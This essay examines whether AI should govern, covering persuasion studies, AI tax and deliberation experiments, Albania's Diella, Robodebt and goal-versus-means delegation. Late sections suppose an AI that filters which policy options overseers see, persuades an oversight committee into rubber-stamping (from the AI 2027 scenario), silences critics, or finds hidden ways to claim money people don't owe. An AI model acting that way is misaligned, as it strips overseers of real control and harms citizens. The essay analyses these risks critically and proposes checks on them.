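A defender of AI rule can reply that human governments routinely change what people want. Public schools teach children to value their country. Parties try to change what voters care about, and smoking bans have made people less tolerant of smoke. Some of the best political changes, including the spread of opposition to slavery, were changes in what people wanted. A rule against ever shaping preferences would be impossible to follow and would have blocked those changes too.

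The reply is right that influence alone can't be the objection. The more important question is whether the ruler controls most of the influence and benefits from the result. In a democracy, the governing party writes the curriculum, but parents contradict teachers, newspapers attack ministers, and the opposition campaigns for different priorities. Voters whose views come from many sources then decide whether the government stays.

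East Germany's rulers faced much weaker checks and didn't need AI to escape them. An AI government could escape such checks more completely if it ran the schools, answered most citizens' questions about politics and conducted the surveys that measured its success. Its citizens' approval would then be weaker evidence in its favour than the approval an elected government gets from voters it doesn't control, though this would not make every AI government worse than every human one.

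### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they must be sour. The philosopher Jon Elster uses the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they can't have, usually without noticing. He contrasts this with deliberately changing one's own desires, as when someone on a low income teaches herself to enjoy cheap food.

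Adaptive preferences make satisfaction a poor measure of a society. If women who are barred from the professions come to prefer staying at home, they may report in a survey that they are content. Their contentment doesn't justify the ban, because they may only have adapted to it.

Rule by AI could have a similar effect on people's wish to govern themselves. Suppose that 20 years after a country hands power to an AI, nine in ten people say they don't miss elections. They may have discovered that voting was a chore, or they may have stopped wanting something they couldn't get back. One way to find out is to restore elections for a while and see whether people value them again. This would work best while many people still remembered choosing a government, and it requires an AI that will give up power if people want elections back.

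Adapting isn't always a mistake. People who lose the use of their legs often come to enjoy other activities, and it would be insulting to dismiss their enjoyment as false. But that enjoyment doesn't show that walking was worthless, just as being content without elections wouldn't show that elections were.

### Reasons and manipulation

If the city's AI proved to residents that the ring road would cost half as much as they believed, and they came to prefer it, they would have changed their minds for a good reason. Their new preferences would be better informed, and it would be sensible to build the road. Rational persuasion gives people relevant reasons and lets them judge for themselves. Manipulation bypasses their judgment, for example by flattering them, exploiting an unrelated fear or hiding a fact that would change their minds.

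AI persuasion is hard to classify in these terms. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded people most when they argued from facts and evidence, which looks like persuasion by reasons. Telling the models to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than simply telling them to be persuasive.

But in the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Someone who hears 37 claims in 15 minutes has many reasons to consider but little time to check them.

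Slowing the process down could give people a better idea of how much weight such a change of mind deserves. Residents could receive the same claims in writing, with a fact-checker's corrections and a reply from the tram's supporters, and vote a month later. If they still preferred the road, the city would have better grounds for building it. Someone other than the AI would have to run this check, because otherwise the AI would be judging whether its own persuasion was reasonable.

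### Consent and rival voices

Perhaps people could consent in advance to having their preferences changed, as a student does when she takes an opera course. If the AI asked residents to approve a campaign that would make them prefer the ring road, they would probably refuse, because by their present preferences they would get a 5 instead of an 8. Asking for consent to each outcome therefore has much the same effect as using initial preferences, including lock-in. Asking for consent to a process makes more sense, such as public hearings with advocates for both projects, before anyone knows which side will win.

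Consent to a process also may not last. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction. Whatever the assistant does, it goes against something she asked for. When a society votes on a process, the results also affect people who voted against it and people who were children at the time. The vote also has to come before the AI influences people, because an AI that had been their main source of news for ten years might be able to produce consent as easily as satisfaction.

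A rival source of influence would be a stronger protection, because the rival would have a reason to point out what the ruler left out. Human rivals may not be enough, since even the coached debaters lost to AI by 4.1 points. They matched the AI when it wrote about 55 words at a time and took a minute and a half over each message. A law could hold the government's AI to that length and pace in political conversations, or the opposition could use its own AI.

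The persuasion experiments tested one persuader at a time, so they can't show what happens when two AIs argue against each other. The two might expose each other's errors. They might also overwhelm people with 74 claims instead of 37, with each side adding more because making more claims is more persuasive. The rivals would also have to be independent. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build these systems can decide which positions their models will argue for, so a government and an opposition that used the same company's model might both depend on that company's choices.

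Someone would have to enforce these protections. An AI with the final say over collective decisions would also have the final say over broadcasting licences, school lessons and limits on how fast it could send messages. It might leave its critics alone, but they would depend on its goodwill unless human courts could stop it from silencing them.

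## What happened when AI systems were given collective decisions to make?

No country has given an AI the final say over its laws. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which AI systems set taxes, shared out money or wrote statements for groups, and from governments that tried to automate part of their work. In the experiments, AI often beat the alternatives at a goal that researchers had chosen and could measure. None of the experiments tested whether an AI could choose a society's goals.

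### Taxes in a simulated economy

In *The AI Economist* (2022), Zheng, Trott and colleagues built a small simulated economy whose workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. Each worker is a program that learns by trial and error to earn money without working too hard. Another program, the planner, sets income tax rates and divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner adjusts its rates as the workers respond to them.

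The researchers chose the planner's goal. In one version it was productivity multiplied by equality. Productivity was total income, and equality ran from 0 (one worker has everything) to 1 (all have the same). In a 2020 version of the study, the planner scored 16 per cent higher than the economist Emmanuel Saez's well-known tax formula, even though the workers had learned to cut their tax bills by alternating between high and low incomes. In economies simple enough for economists to work out the best tax from theory, the planner arrived at the same answer.

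This is a success at a hard problem, since tax formulas don't easily account for people who change jobs or rearrange their income. The advantage was smaller when human players replaced the simulated workers. The AI's taxes then did about as well as Saez's formula on equality and productivity, and better on a measure that gives more weight to the poor.

The planner's choice of policy also depended on the goal it was given. Suppose one tax policy gives productivity of 100 and equality of 0.5, while another gives 70 and 0.8. If the goal is to maximize productivity times equality, the policies score 50 and 56, so the planner would choose the second. If the researchers had given equality less weight by using its square root, the scores would have been about 71 and 63, and the planner would have chosen the first. The simulation can show what each policy does to income and equality, but not which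 score a country ought to use.

*LLM Economist* (2025), a later study by Karten, Li and colleagues, used language models for both the workers and the planner. The researchers gave up to 100 simulated workers personal descriptions based on American census data, and had another language model propose tax rates. Its rates produced more total welfare than Saez's formula, and the result improved further when the workers voted periodically. The workers were more varied than in the earlier study and could describe what they wanted in words. But the researchers still chose total welfare as the goal, and both the voters and the welfare were simulated.

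### A rule that wins votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues had groups of four people play an investment game. In each round the players received money, often in unequal amounts, and decided how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grew, and a rule divided it among them. The researchers trained an AI on simulated players that imitated real ones. Its goal was to design a rule that players would vote for, and it was not given a definition of fairness. New participants then tried the AI's rule and a rival rule, and voted on which to use for another round.

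The AI's rule won most votes against several standard rules, including an equal split. It mainly rewarded people for the share of their own money they contributed. Suppose one player puts in 5 of their 10 coins, another puts in all 4 of theirs, and the fund grows by 60 per cent to 14.4. Dividing the fund in proportion to the number of coins contributed gives the richer player 8 coins and the poorer player 6.4. Dividing it in proportion to the share of their own coins each player contributed gives them 4.8 and 9.6. The AI's rule was closer to the second method, and it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their money.

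Defenders of AI rule can fairly cite this result, because nobody programmed the AI to compensate for unequal starting wealth or to punish free riders, and real people preferred its rule after experiencing it. None of these experiments comes closer to an AI working out a collective goal from people's own judgments.

The researchers still chose votes as the measure of success, and a vote can favour a rule that treats the minority badly. In a group with one rich player and three poor ones, an AI rewarded for votes gains little from satisfying the rich player. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a tyranny of the majority and say their method is not a recipe for putting AI in charge of public policy. The players also saw the effects of each rule within minutes, and only money was at stake.

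A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), trained an AI to increase players' total return in a game where they could either replenish a shared resource or keep what they received. The AI's policy produced a larger surplus and divided it more equally. The researchers then studied the policy and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand and that was more popular with players. In this case, people could use what the AI had discovered without leaving any decisions to it.

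### Statements for a divided group

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several group statements, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule then compares the drafts in pairs and picks a winner. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new one.

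The researchers chose the goal, a statement that the group would endorse. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and outside judges rated them clearer and fairer. Groups were also less divided after the process than before. The revised statements took account of minority criticisms. The mediators weren't professionals, so a skilled one might have done better, but the system could serve many more groups than skilled mediators could.

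Other projects have given language models similar jobs. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, sort these into summarising what people say, combining their opinions, representing individuals, and running discussions. In one project that combined opinions, a model wrote a short list of statements about abortion policy and assigned one to each participant; 84 per cent said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". In another project, researchers trained models on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to predict a person's political preferences, so that a model might later stand in for that person in a collective decision.

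Lazar and Manuali think language models should be kept well away from formal decisions but could strengthen public debate, for example by helping people find information and hold leaders to account. They argue that people who are unequal and disagree deeply need a fair and transparent procedure to reconcile their interests, and that some parts of democracy are valuable regardless of their results. Even if a model saved someone the trouble of voting by predicting her vote with perfect accuracy, she would not have taken part in the decision.

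Flechtner (2026) makes a different objection to the Habermas Machine in *The Deliberative Deficit*. Participants ranked the AI's statements but did not deliberate with one another directly, so a high ranking could mean that they had worked through their differences or that the AI had found wording vague enough for everyone to accept. Flechtner doesn't claim that the result is wrong, only that we can't tell from the rankings which happened. The fall in division counts somewhat in the system's favour, but either explanation could account for it.

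### Can AIs deliberate among themselves?

Flechtner also examined deliberation among AIs. The study included 1,980 runs, each with five AI agents, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated. The models were from late 2025 and included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Before and after each discussion, the agents rated statements about the topic and ranked several policies. In a third of the runs, they completed both surveys with no discussion in between, to show how much their answers would vary without it.

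These topics have no agreed right answer, so Flechtner scored the groups with the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for human assemblies. It measures whether people who think alike about the considerations also favour similar policies:

DRI = 1 − (2 ÷ number of pairs) × Σ |ρ(considerations) − ρ(policies)|

For each pair of participants, ρ is the correlation between their answers, and Σ adds up the gaps for all pairs. Suppose a group has two members, whose views on the considerations have a correlation of 0.8 and whose policy rankings have a correlation of 0.7. The gap between the two correlations is 0.1, so the index is 0.8. If the correlation between their policy rankings were −0.2 instead, the gap would be 1 and the index −1. Two people who disagree about everything can still have a high score, because the index is higher when people share an understanding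 of what they disagree about.

| Measure | AI groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Rise in the index | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Spread of views at the start | about 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in spread after discussion | +0.26 to +0.37 | −1.21 |

The AIs justified their views and treated each other with respect about as well as people do. But even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their index rose by less than a third as much as it did in the human assemblies, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the AIs' rise includes zero. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on a practical question about a bridge in the Australian city of Fremantle. Discussion lowered the index on Swiss healthcare reform and on how the Swedish city of Uppsala should treat begging.

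The agents also began with about a third of the diversity of the human assemblies. Mixing models from different companies raised diversity only to about 9.5. In a pilot with 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the agents personas based on real participants' survey answers, which raised it to 27.7, well above the human figure, but the index still didn't improve. People in the assemblies had mostly changed their policy preferences to fit the considerations they shared, while the agents changed their view of the considerations and kept their policy preferences.

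The comparison is unfair to the AIs in some ways. Their index could have risen only slightly partly because agents that begin with similar views have fewer differences to reconcile. The agents also had only two rounds of discussion, and newer models might do better. In a separate study that Flechtner cites, 54 models individually took the same kind of survey. Their average score was 0.18, against 0.34 for people, but more than half of the models did about as well as people.

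An AI government could listen to real citizens instead of simulating them. The findings count more against proposals that have machines debate in people's place, such as Bentham's Bulldog's moral parliament. If one model played all the delegates, they might discuss the abortion law politely but never argue the opposing case as strongly as its human supporters would. Flechtner concludes that language models can support people's reasoning about contested questions, but that nothing so far justifies treating them as independent deliberators.

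### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI called Diella would join his cabinet. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025), Diella would manage and award all public tenders, the contracts that private companies compete for, and help make them "100% free of corruption". Rama's government had therefore chosen the goal, which almost any Albanian could support.

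Diella already existed as a chatbot that answered questions on the government's online services portal. The national information agency, AKSHI, had built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. A decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Two weeks after the announcement, Kayser-Bril wrote in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Diella wasn't really part of the government.

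A year later there was still no sign that Diella had awarded a tender. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026) reports that journalists at the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found Diella's role in procurement still unclear. The head of Albania's procurement agency told them the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications.

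Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating AKSHI itself. They allege that its officials rigged tenders for a criminal group that won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. AKSHI's director has been charged and placed under house arrest. Nothing indicates that anyone used Diella's platform for the alleged crimes, but people willing to rig a tender might also be able to tamper with the system that awards it. An IT specialist quoted in von Rechenberg's *Korruptionsbekämpfung per KI?* complained that nobody had explained how the AI was trained or what data it used.

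Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the decrees that mention Diella. On 8 October 2026 the court refused, mainly because the decrees addressed one prime minister and set no general rules that it could review. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court's reasons, published in November, describe Diella as a tool for processing procurement data, with no legal personality and no ability to act independently. The official who holds the legal power remains responsible for anything done with Diella. The court therefore found that Albania legally had no AI minister, and its ruling did not approve of government by AI. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për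 ministren virtuale* (2026).

In November 2026 the government used a video of the avatar to present a new model of centralised procurement. Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, meant to focus on a range of procurement procedures. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* quotes him as saying that, contrary to early statements about the project, the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen" and anyone with concerns could check it by hand. The change is sensible and moves the project further from the original promise of an incorruptible minister.

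Diella is therefore no evidence that AI governs well or badly. Awarding tenders would still be a reasonable test, because it is closer to a bounded task than most government work. Albania could randomly assign tenders to the AI or to officials, then compare the prices paid, the number of bidders and the complaints that courts upheld. Even a good result would cover only part of the problem. If an official writes that the supplier of a hospital scanner must have 15 years' experience and an office in a particular town, knowing that only one company qualifies, an AI that scored every bid perfectly would still give that company the contract.

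### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used simple automation to find people who had supposedly received too much in welfare payments. The system compared two sets of records, did some arithmetic and sent out letters. It made decisions about real people, although it wasn't AI in the modern sense.

Australian welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office recorded earnings only over longer periods, often a whole year, so the scheme divided the total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The scheme's calculation would give her earnings of A$1,000 in every fortnight, and she could be told to repay the benefits. She would then have to prove that she didn't owe the money, sometimes with payslips that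 were several years old.

Ministers and senior officials chose the goal and measured success largely by savings. The government counted on more than A$1 billion in savings in its 2015 budget, and by that measure the scheme could look like a success. Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 cases a year, and at its peak the scheme sent out about that many letters in a week.

The law was instead meant to pay people what they were entitled to and recover only what they owed. A false debt counted towards the savings unless the person disproved it, so mistakes could increase the savings figure. Goodhart's law doesn't fully explain the mistakes, because averaging was unreliable from the start for anyone with an irregular income. The savings figures also left out the moral harm, including the distress of people who received demands they couldn't pay.

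In 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on income averaging was unlawful. It had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the Robodebt scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard evidence from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

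A modern language model could probably explain why averaging fails for someone who worked for half the year, so Robodebt doesn't show that a capable AI would make the same mistake. But better reasoning wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the government already had access to it. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the department responsible for welfare policy advised that averaging didn't fit the law. After it began, members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled against such debts. The government didn't appeal, so the rulings never became binding precedents, and it kept sending the letters.

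An AI told to apply the welfare law might have refused to average anyone's income, while one told to maximise savings might have started averaging without being told to and found less obvious ways to claim money that people didn't owe. Officials would have found the second AI's results easier to report, because the budget listed savings but not people wrongly accused.

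## Could people choose the goals and leave the means to AI?

The importance of the goal in the Robodebt case suggests that people could decide what government should aim for and leave an AI to work out how to achieve it. Governing would then be more like driving, where the passenger chooses the destination and the car picks the route. Much of premise 2, that governing is the kind of task an AI can do markedly better than people, could then still hold, because people would settle the contested goals themselves.

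### Citizens in the driver's seat

In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), the philosopher Thomas Christiano defends this division of labour between citizens and human experts. Few citizens have time to learn enough economics to choose between trade policies. Christiano argues that they are still "in the driver's seat" if they choose society's aims and everyone else in government faithfully pursues those aims.

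Christiano asks citizens to choose fairly definite aims, set the constraints that government has to respect, and provide "trade-off schedules" for aims that conflict. Such a schedule might set how much extra travel time to accept for each life saved on the roads. He leaves these choices to citizens because modern societies have no publicly accepted standard of moral expertise. Some people may judge aims better than others, but citizens have to decide for themselves whom to listen to.

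Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy, objects to having people choose only the goals in *Values-Only Voting?* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2017). He compares the arrangement to a yacht owner who names a destination and leaves the sailing to a captain. The owner can at least tell whether she has arrived in Bermuda or Haiti. But if voters elect a Full Employment Party and unemployment doubles within four years, the party may have failed, or it may have done the best anyone could in terrible circumstances. To tell which, voters would need the expertise they lacked in the first place.

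Christiano once thought it was enough for experts to pursue citizens' aims, even if citizens couldn't tell whether they were doing so. The philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that citizens also need reasonable grounds for confidence that experts are doing this. He now thinks competition can provide those grounds. Rival parties and researchers understand enough of each other's work to expose serious errors, so voters can watch for objections without following the argument. This works only if the critics can spot the errors. If an AI understood the economy far better than any of its critics, voters could conclude little from a lack of objections. Other AIs might point out its errors, though AI models often make the same mistakes.

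### How a central bank balances inflation and unemployment

Many countries already divide the work this way when they set interest rates. Elected politicians set an objective, such as stable prices, and a central bank's economists pursue it. The Market for Ideas calls this "means-based technocracy". Under "ends-based technocracy", the experts would choose the objective too.

Economists often write a central bank's goal as a loss function, a formula that measures how far results fall short. A common version is

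L = (inflation − target)² + λ(output gap)²

Inflation is the yearly rise in prices, and the target is often 2 per cent. The output gap is the percentage by which the economy produces more or less than it can sustain without pushing up inflation. When the gap is negative, unemployment is usually higher than it needs to be. Because each term is squared, misses in either direction count, and a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. λ (lambda) is the weight on output relative to inflation.

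Suppose inflation is 5 per cent and the bank can raise interest rates by a lot or a little.

| Plan | Inflation afterwards | Output gap | L if λ = 0.25 | L if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rise | 2% | −3% | 2.25 | 9 |
| Small rise | 4% | −1% | 4.25 | 5 |

The large rise is better if λ is below 0.5, and the small one if it is above. As a rough rule, US unemployment goes up by one point when output falls by two per cent, so the large rise would put about 1.7 million more people there out of work than the small one. Choosing λ means deciding whether bringing inflation down by two more points justifies that extra unemployment.

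A better forecaster could lower L. If an AI detected the inflation a few months earlier, the bank might act sooner and get inflation down to 3 per cent with an output gap of only −1 per cent. The loss would then be 1.25 or 2, depending on λ, which is lower than the loss under either plan at the same λ. But the bank can't work out from a forecast what λ should be.

Politicians rarely give λ a number either. Congress has told the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices, without saying how to weigh them. The Federal Reserve also chose its own 2 per cent inflation target. So even in the model case, unelected officials help choose the goals. An AI that worked out λ from those officials' past decisions would adopt their priorities, which voters might never have agreed to.

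Delegation to central banks is easier to accept because they have a narrow mandate, they publish a record that outsiders can check, and politicians can replace their leaders or change the law. Rost observes that these safeguards can partly make up for each other's weaknesses, since a bank that explains its decisions badly still has to answer to legislators and may lose its governor. He argues that the safeguards would all fail at once under an AI far more capable than its overseers, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the AI's work.

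That argument is persuasive for an AI with a broad mandate, but less so for one that only sets interest rates. If an independent statistics office reports inflation of 6 per cent, legislators don't need to follow the AI's reasoning to see that it has missed its target. They would still struggle to judge whether its explanation for the miss was a good one.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

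In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson proposes extending the division to almost all legislation, in a system he calls futarchy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which could start from national income and add things such as health, leisure and the environment. Betting markets would then determine which policies become law.

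For each proposal, people would trade an asset that eventually pays out according to W, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one market, trades count only if the proposal becomes law. In the other, they count only if it doesn't. Suppose the asset costs 62 cents in the first market and 58 cents in the second. Traders then expect welfare to be higher with the policy, so it passes. In symbols, a policy N replaces the status quo Q if the market clearly shows that

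E[W | N] > E[W | Q]

where E[W | N] is the welfare that traders expect if the policy passes.

Hanson had human speculators in mind, but AI forecasters could trade in these markets too. Officials wouldn't need to decide which AI was most accurate, because inaccurate ones would lose money. In a shorter statement, *Futarchy*, Hanson argues against simply putting the best experts in charge, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the people who know most. If a country permanently appointed one AI, that AI would also soon stop being the best informed.

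As with forecasts about police budgets, traders' estimates may not show what a policy would cause. For example, investors might value a company more highly if its board keeps the chief executive, simply because the board knows more than they do and they take its decision as good news. Hanson's remedy is to have the market price determine the decision within a short fixed period, so that traders learn nothing new from the decision.

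Futarchy leaves much for representatives to decide. Hanson suggests that once companies have used prediction markets successfully, a government agency could try them on monetary policy, where he thinks people largely agree on which outcomes are good. His example score is economic growth minus unemployment minus inflation, added up over ten years, with a small penalty for changing policy. One point of unemployment therefore counts as much as one point of inflation, though Hanson acknowledges that specialists sometimes disagree about such weights.

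He suggests that a country measuring national welfare might give foreigners 10 per cent of the weight it gives citizens, and allies and likely immigrants 50 per cent. Whoever chose those numbers would settle much of the country's immigration and foreign aid policy before anyone proposed a law. Futarchy has the advantage of making these choices explicit, but they include much of what people now argue about in elections.

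Citizens also need to know whether the policies worked. In BBC Focus (2009), Hanson says that they can keep control of national goals if they can judge a policy's results afterwards. That condition is reasonable for interest rates, but much harder to meet for a pension reform whose results take 40 years to appear.

### Sætra's magical decision box

The political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, applies the division directly to AI. His argument has three premises:

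1. A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are.
2. It should adopt the policies that do best by that standard.
3. In certain complex areas, AI is better than people at finding and carrying out those policies.

He concludes that AI should have the power to make policy in those areas. The third premise is an assumption about the future, since he doesn't think the AI of 2020 could do the job.

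Sætra asks readers to imagine a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. Rigorous tests show that its policies are much better than those of human experts, but nobody can work out how it reaches them. He thinks a society could reasonably use it, because politicians already rely on economists whose reasoning they can't follow, and they can judge both the economists and the box by results.

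He answers the objection that people need to take part in politics by saying that they would still debate what a good society is. They might find it easier to participate, because they wouldn't need to understand the details of policy. His defence also depends on people keeping democratic control of society's fundamental goals, a human council supervising the AI, and a way to step in or scale the AI back if it fails. He notes that the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted many machine learning systems because their developers had trained them on normal behaviour.

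Sætra calls this a shallow defence partly because it leaves out serious problems such as bias and loss of freedom. He also admits that a real AI, unlike the box, would come from companies with their own values and an interest in profit. Still, his proposal is much easier to defend than giving an AI the final say over everything, because under it people could change the AI's goals or take back its powers.

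Fundamental values are too vague to determine what an AI should do. Sætra suggests that AI could control speed limits to keep traffic flowing while minimising casualties. But casualties would be lowest if nobody drove, so the AI needs to know how many minutes of delay to accept for each injury avoided. Citizens who voted for "safety and mobility" wouldn't have specified that number. Combining ten goals into a single score requires at least nine such exchange rates. If the AI or its council sets them, it is choosing goals as well as means. Sætra's proposal therefore needs Christiano's trade-off schedules, which are much harder to write than a list of values.

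### When people object to the means

Suppose a city asks an AI to reduce burglary as cheaply as possible. Better street lighting would cut burglaries by 10 per cent for $10 million. Locking up people whom a computer model identifies as likely to commit burglary would cut burglaries by 15 per cent for $8 million. The second plan is better on both counts, but most people would reject it because it imprisons people who have done nothing wrong. They care about the city's methods as well as the results.

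The city could forbid imprisonment without trial, and Christiano's scheme allows for such constraints. Hanson suggests that representatives could protect rights by subtracting points from the welfare score whenever someone violates one, or that courts could block the policy.

Lowering a plan's score for each wrongful imprisonment can give a different result from letting a court block the plan. Suppose each wrongful imprisonment lowers the score by 0.001, and a plan that imprisons 20 innocent people raises the rest of the score by 0.05. The plan still gains 0.03 overall, so it passes. A court could stop it however large the gain, but judges would then be examining the means, which people had hoped to leave to the AI.

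Listing forbidden methods gets harder as the AI gets more inventive. Human officials mostly choose among familiar methods, so lawmakers have a fair idea of what to rule out. But people would use an AI partly because it might find methods nobody has thought of, which lawmakers would not have known to forbid.

Politicians could also write the means they prefer into the goals. Hanson points out that representatives who wanted a particular road could define national welfare so that it rises sharply if the government builds it. Traders would then have to agree that building the road increases welfare. He would let courts strike down such definitions, and thinks that at worst the system would go back to something like ordinary democracy.

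### Goals that change along the way

Goals that people set in advance don't cover every case. Suppose a government asks an AI to prevent deaths from flooding at the lowest cost. The AI finds that the cheapest plan is to abandon a 900-year-old village to the sea and rehouse its 300 residents inland. Nobody would die, but the government never said how much the village itself was worth, because it didn't expect the question. The AI could ignore the village's history or guess what people would want, but the decision stays with people only if it asks them.

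Hanson compares such omissions to bugs in a program. He proposes a second market, in which people bet on welfare as representatives will define it a year later. If traders expect parliament to start counting historic villages, and the plan would lower the new score, they can block the plan before the sea arrives. This is a clever safeguard, but it works only if representatives examine particular policies closely enough to notice what their definition left out, so they can't set the goals and then ignore the means.

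People also change their goals when they learn what is possible. Brennan argues that voters can't sensibly choose between economic growth and protecting the environment until they know how much of one they must give up for the other. Suppose voters want to end all road deaths, then learn from an AI that it can prevent 90 per cent of them for $1 billion a year, but that preventing the rest would require a 20-mile-an-hour limit on motorways. Many would probably settle for 90 per cent because they now knew what preventing every death would require, not because they had been wrong about their values.

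People would therefore have to state a goal, learn from the AI what it could achieve, and revise the goal, repeating this as needed. Ministers already work this way with their advisers. But whoever reports what is possible has a lot of influence over what people choose. If an AI found 30 workable plans and showed people only three, it would have made most of the decision.

In a comment on *Types of Handoff to AIs*, an essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, a reader suggested the term "epistemic handoff" for this problem, in which a president makes every decision himself but bases them all on an AI's briefings. Letting the opposition commission its own list of plans from a different AI would help, provided the two AIs didn't leave out the same options.

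### The committee that stopped objecting

People can keep the legal power to overrule an AI and still stop using it. Kokotajlo gives an example from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario. A group of superintelligent AIs called Safer-4 works for the United States and follows written rules that require it to obey a human Oversight Committee. It negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the committee raises no objections. Whenever members had objected before, Safer-4 patiently explained why they were wrong, and they eventually agreed.

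Kokotajlo compares the committee to a child king who leaves everything to his grand vizier. The king's word is still law, but in practice the vizier makes the decisions, so anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier's mind.

The committee's behaviour may be sensible. If its members had objected 50 times and been wrong every time, a simple statistical rule would give their next objection about a 2 per cent chance of being right. But they know only that Safer-4 changed their minds, which it might have done because it was right or because it was extremely persuasive. Some of their objections may also have been about values. If a member thinks the treaty gives up too much independence for a little more security, no explanation of the treaty's effects can prove her wrong.

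One way to check whether oversight still works is to test the overseers. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of luggage and counting how many the screeners notice. Similarly, an independent office could add proposals that clearly conflict with the public's stated goals to those the oversight committee reviews. If the committee caught only two out of 20, its approval would be very weak evidence that a proposal served those goals.

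Kokotajlo also expects people to make the opposite mistake of insisting on a "human in the loop" long after human approval has started to do more harm than good by slowing decisions down. He may be right, and approval that is only a formality isn't worth much delay. But without effective human control, the arrangement is no longer the one that Christiano and Sætra defend.

The power to take back control can also become useless if people lose the skills to exercise it. Brennan worries that voters who leave all the means to others will get even worse at judging them. The same could happen to experts. After an AI had set interest rates for 30 years, hardly anyone would have experience of doing it. Sætra's backup arrangements would therefore need people who keep practising, perhaps a committee that publishes the rate it would have chosen each month. This would cost money and might look wasteful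 while the AI did well.

### Where the division works, and where it could create a duty

The division works best when people can state the goal and its trade-offs fairly precisely, the AI has only a few familiar tools, someone else measures the results, and mistakes are easy to reverse. Timing traffic lights meets these conditions well. Setting interest rates also fits if elected politicians choose the target and λ, although many people can lose their jobs before anyone corrects a bad decision.

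Criminal sentencing is hard to divide into goals for people and means for AI, because a sentence may aim to punish, deter and reform an offender, and people disagree about how to balance these aims. Rost describes a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider an algorithm's estimate of an offender's risk, but didn't let the algorithm determine the sentence. Going to war is even harder to divide this way, because the means are themselves a moral question and nobody can undo the deaths.

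Where the division works well, a limited duty to delegate could arise. Suppose an AI has shown that it can keep both inflation and unemployment lower than a central bank's committee can. Elected politicians would still set the target and λ, and could take the job back from the AI at any time. If the committee refused to use the AI, people would lose jobs or savings for no good reason. The principle behind the case against human driving applies here, because the AI is a safer means to the same end. Citizens would lose little self-government, since they don't set interest rates now.

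The evidence would have to be strong, and it would be slow to gather because the Federal Reserve normally sets rates only eight times a year and recessions are rare. An AI could first publish its forecasts and recommended rates alongside the bank's for several years. This would test its forecasts, but it wouldn't show what would have happened if the bank had followed the AI's recommendations. Until there was better evidence, the bank's duty might only be to consult the AI and explain any disagreement.

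Even a proven duty would apply only to officials responsible for a particular task, and it would end if the AI's results got worse or the public changed its goals in a way the AI couldn't handle. Such duties could still add up. Rost argues that if an AI is better than every human institution at every task, there will be constant pressure to widen its mandate. If a parliament has handed over interest rates and traffic lights because the AI manages them better, it will need a different kind of reason to keep the next task, such as that the task involves choosing the country's goals.

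## Do the same difficulties count equally against human government?

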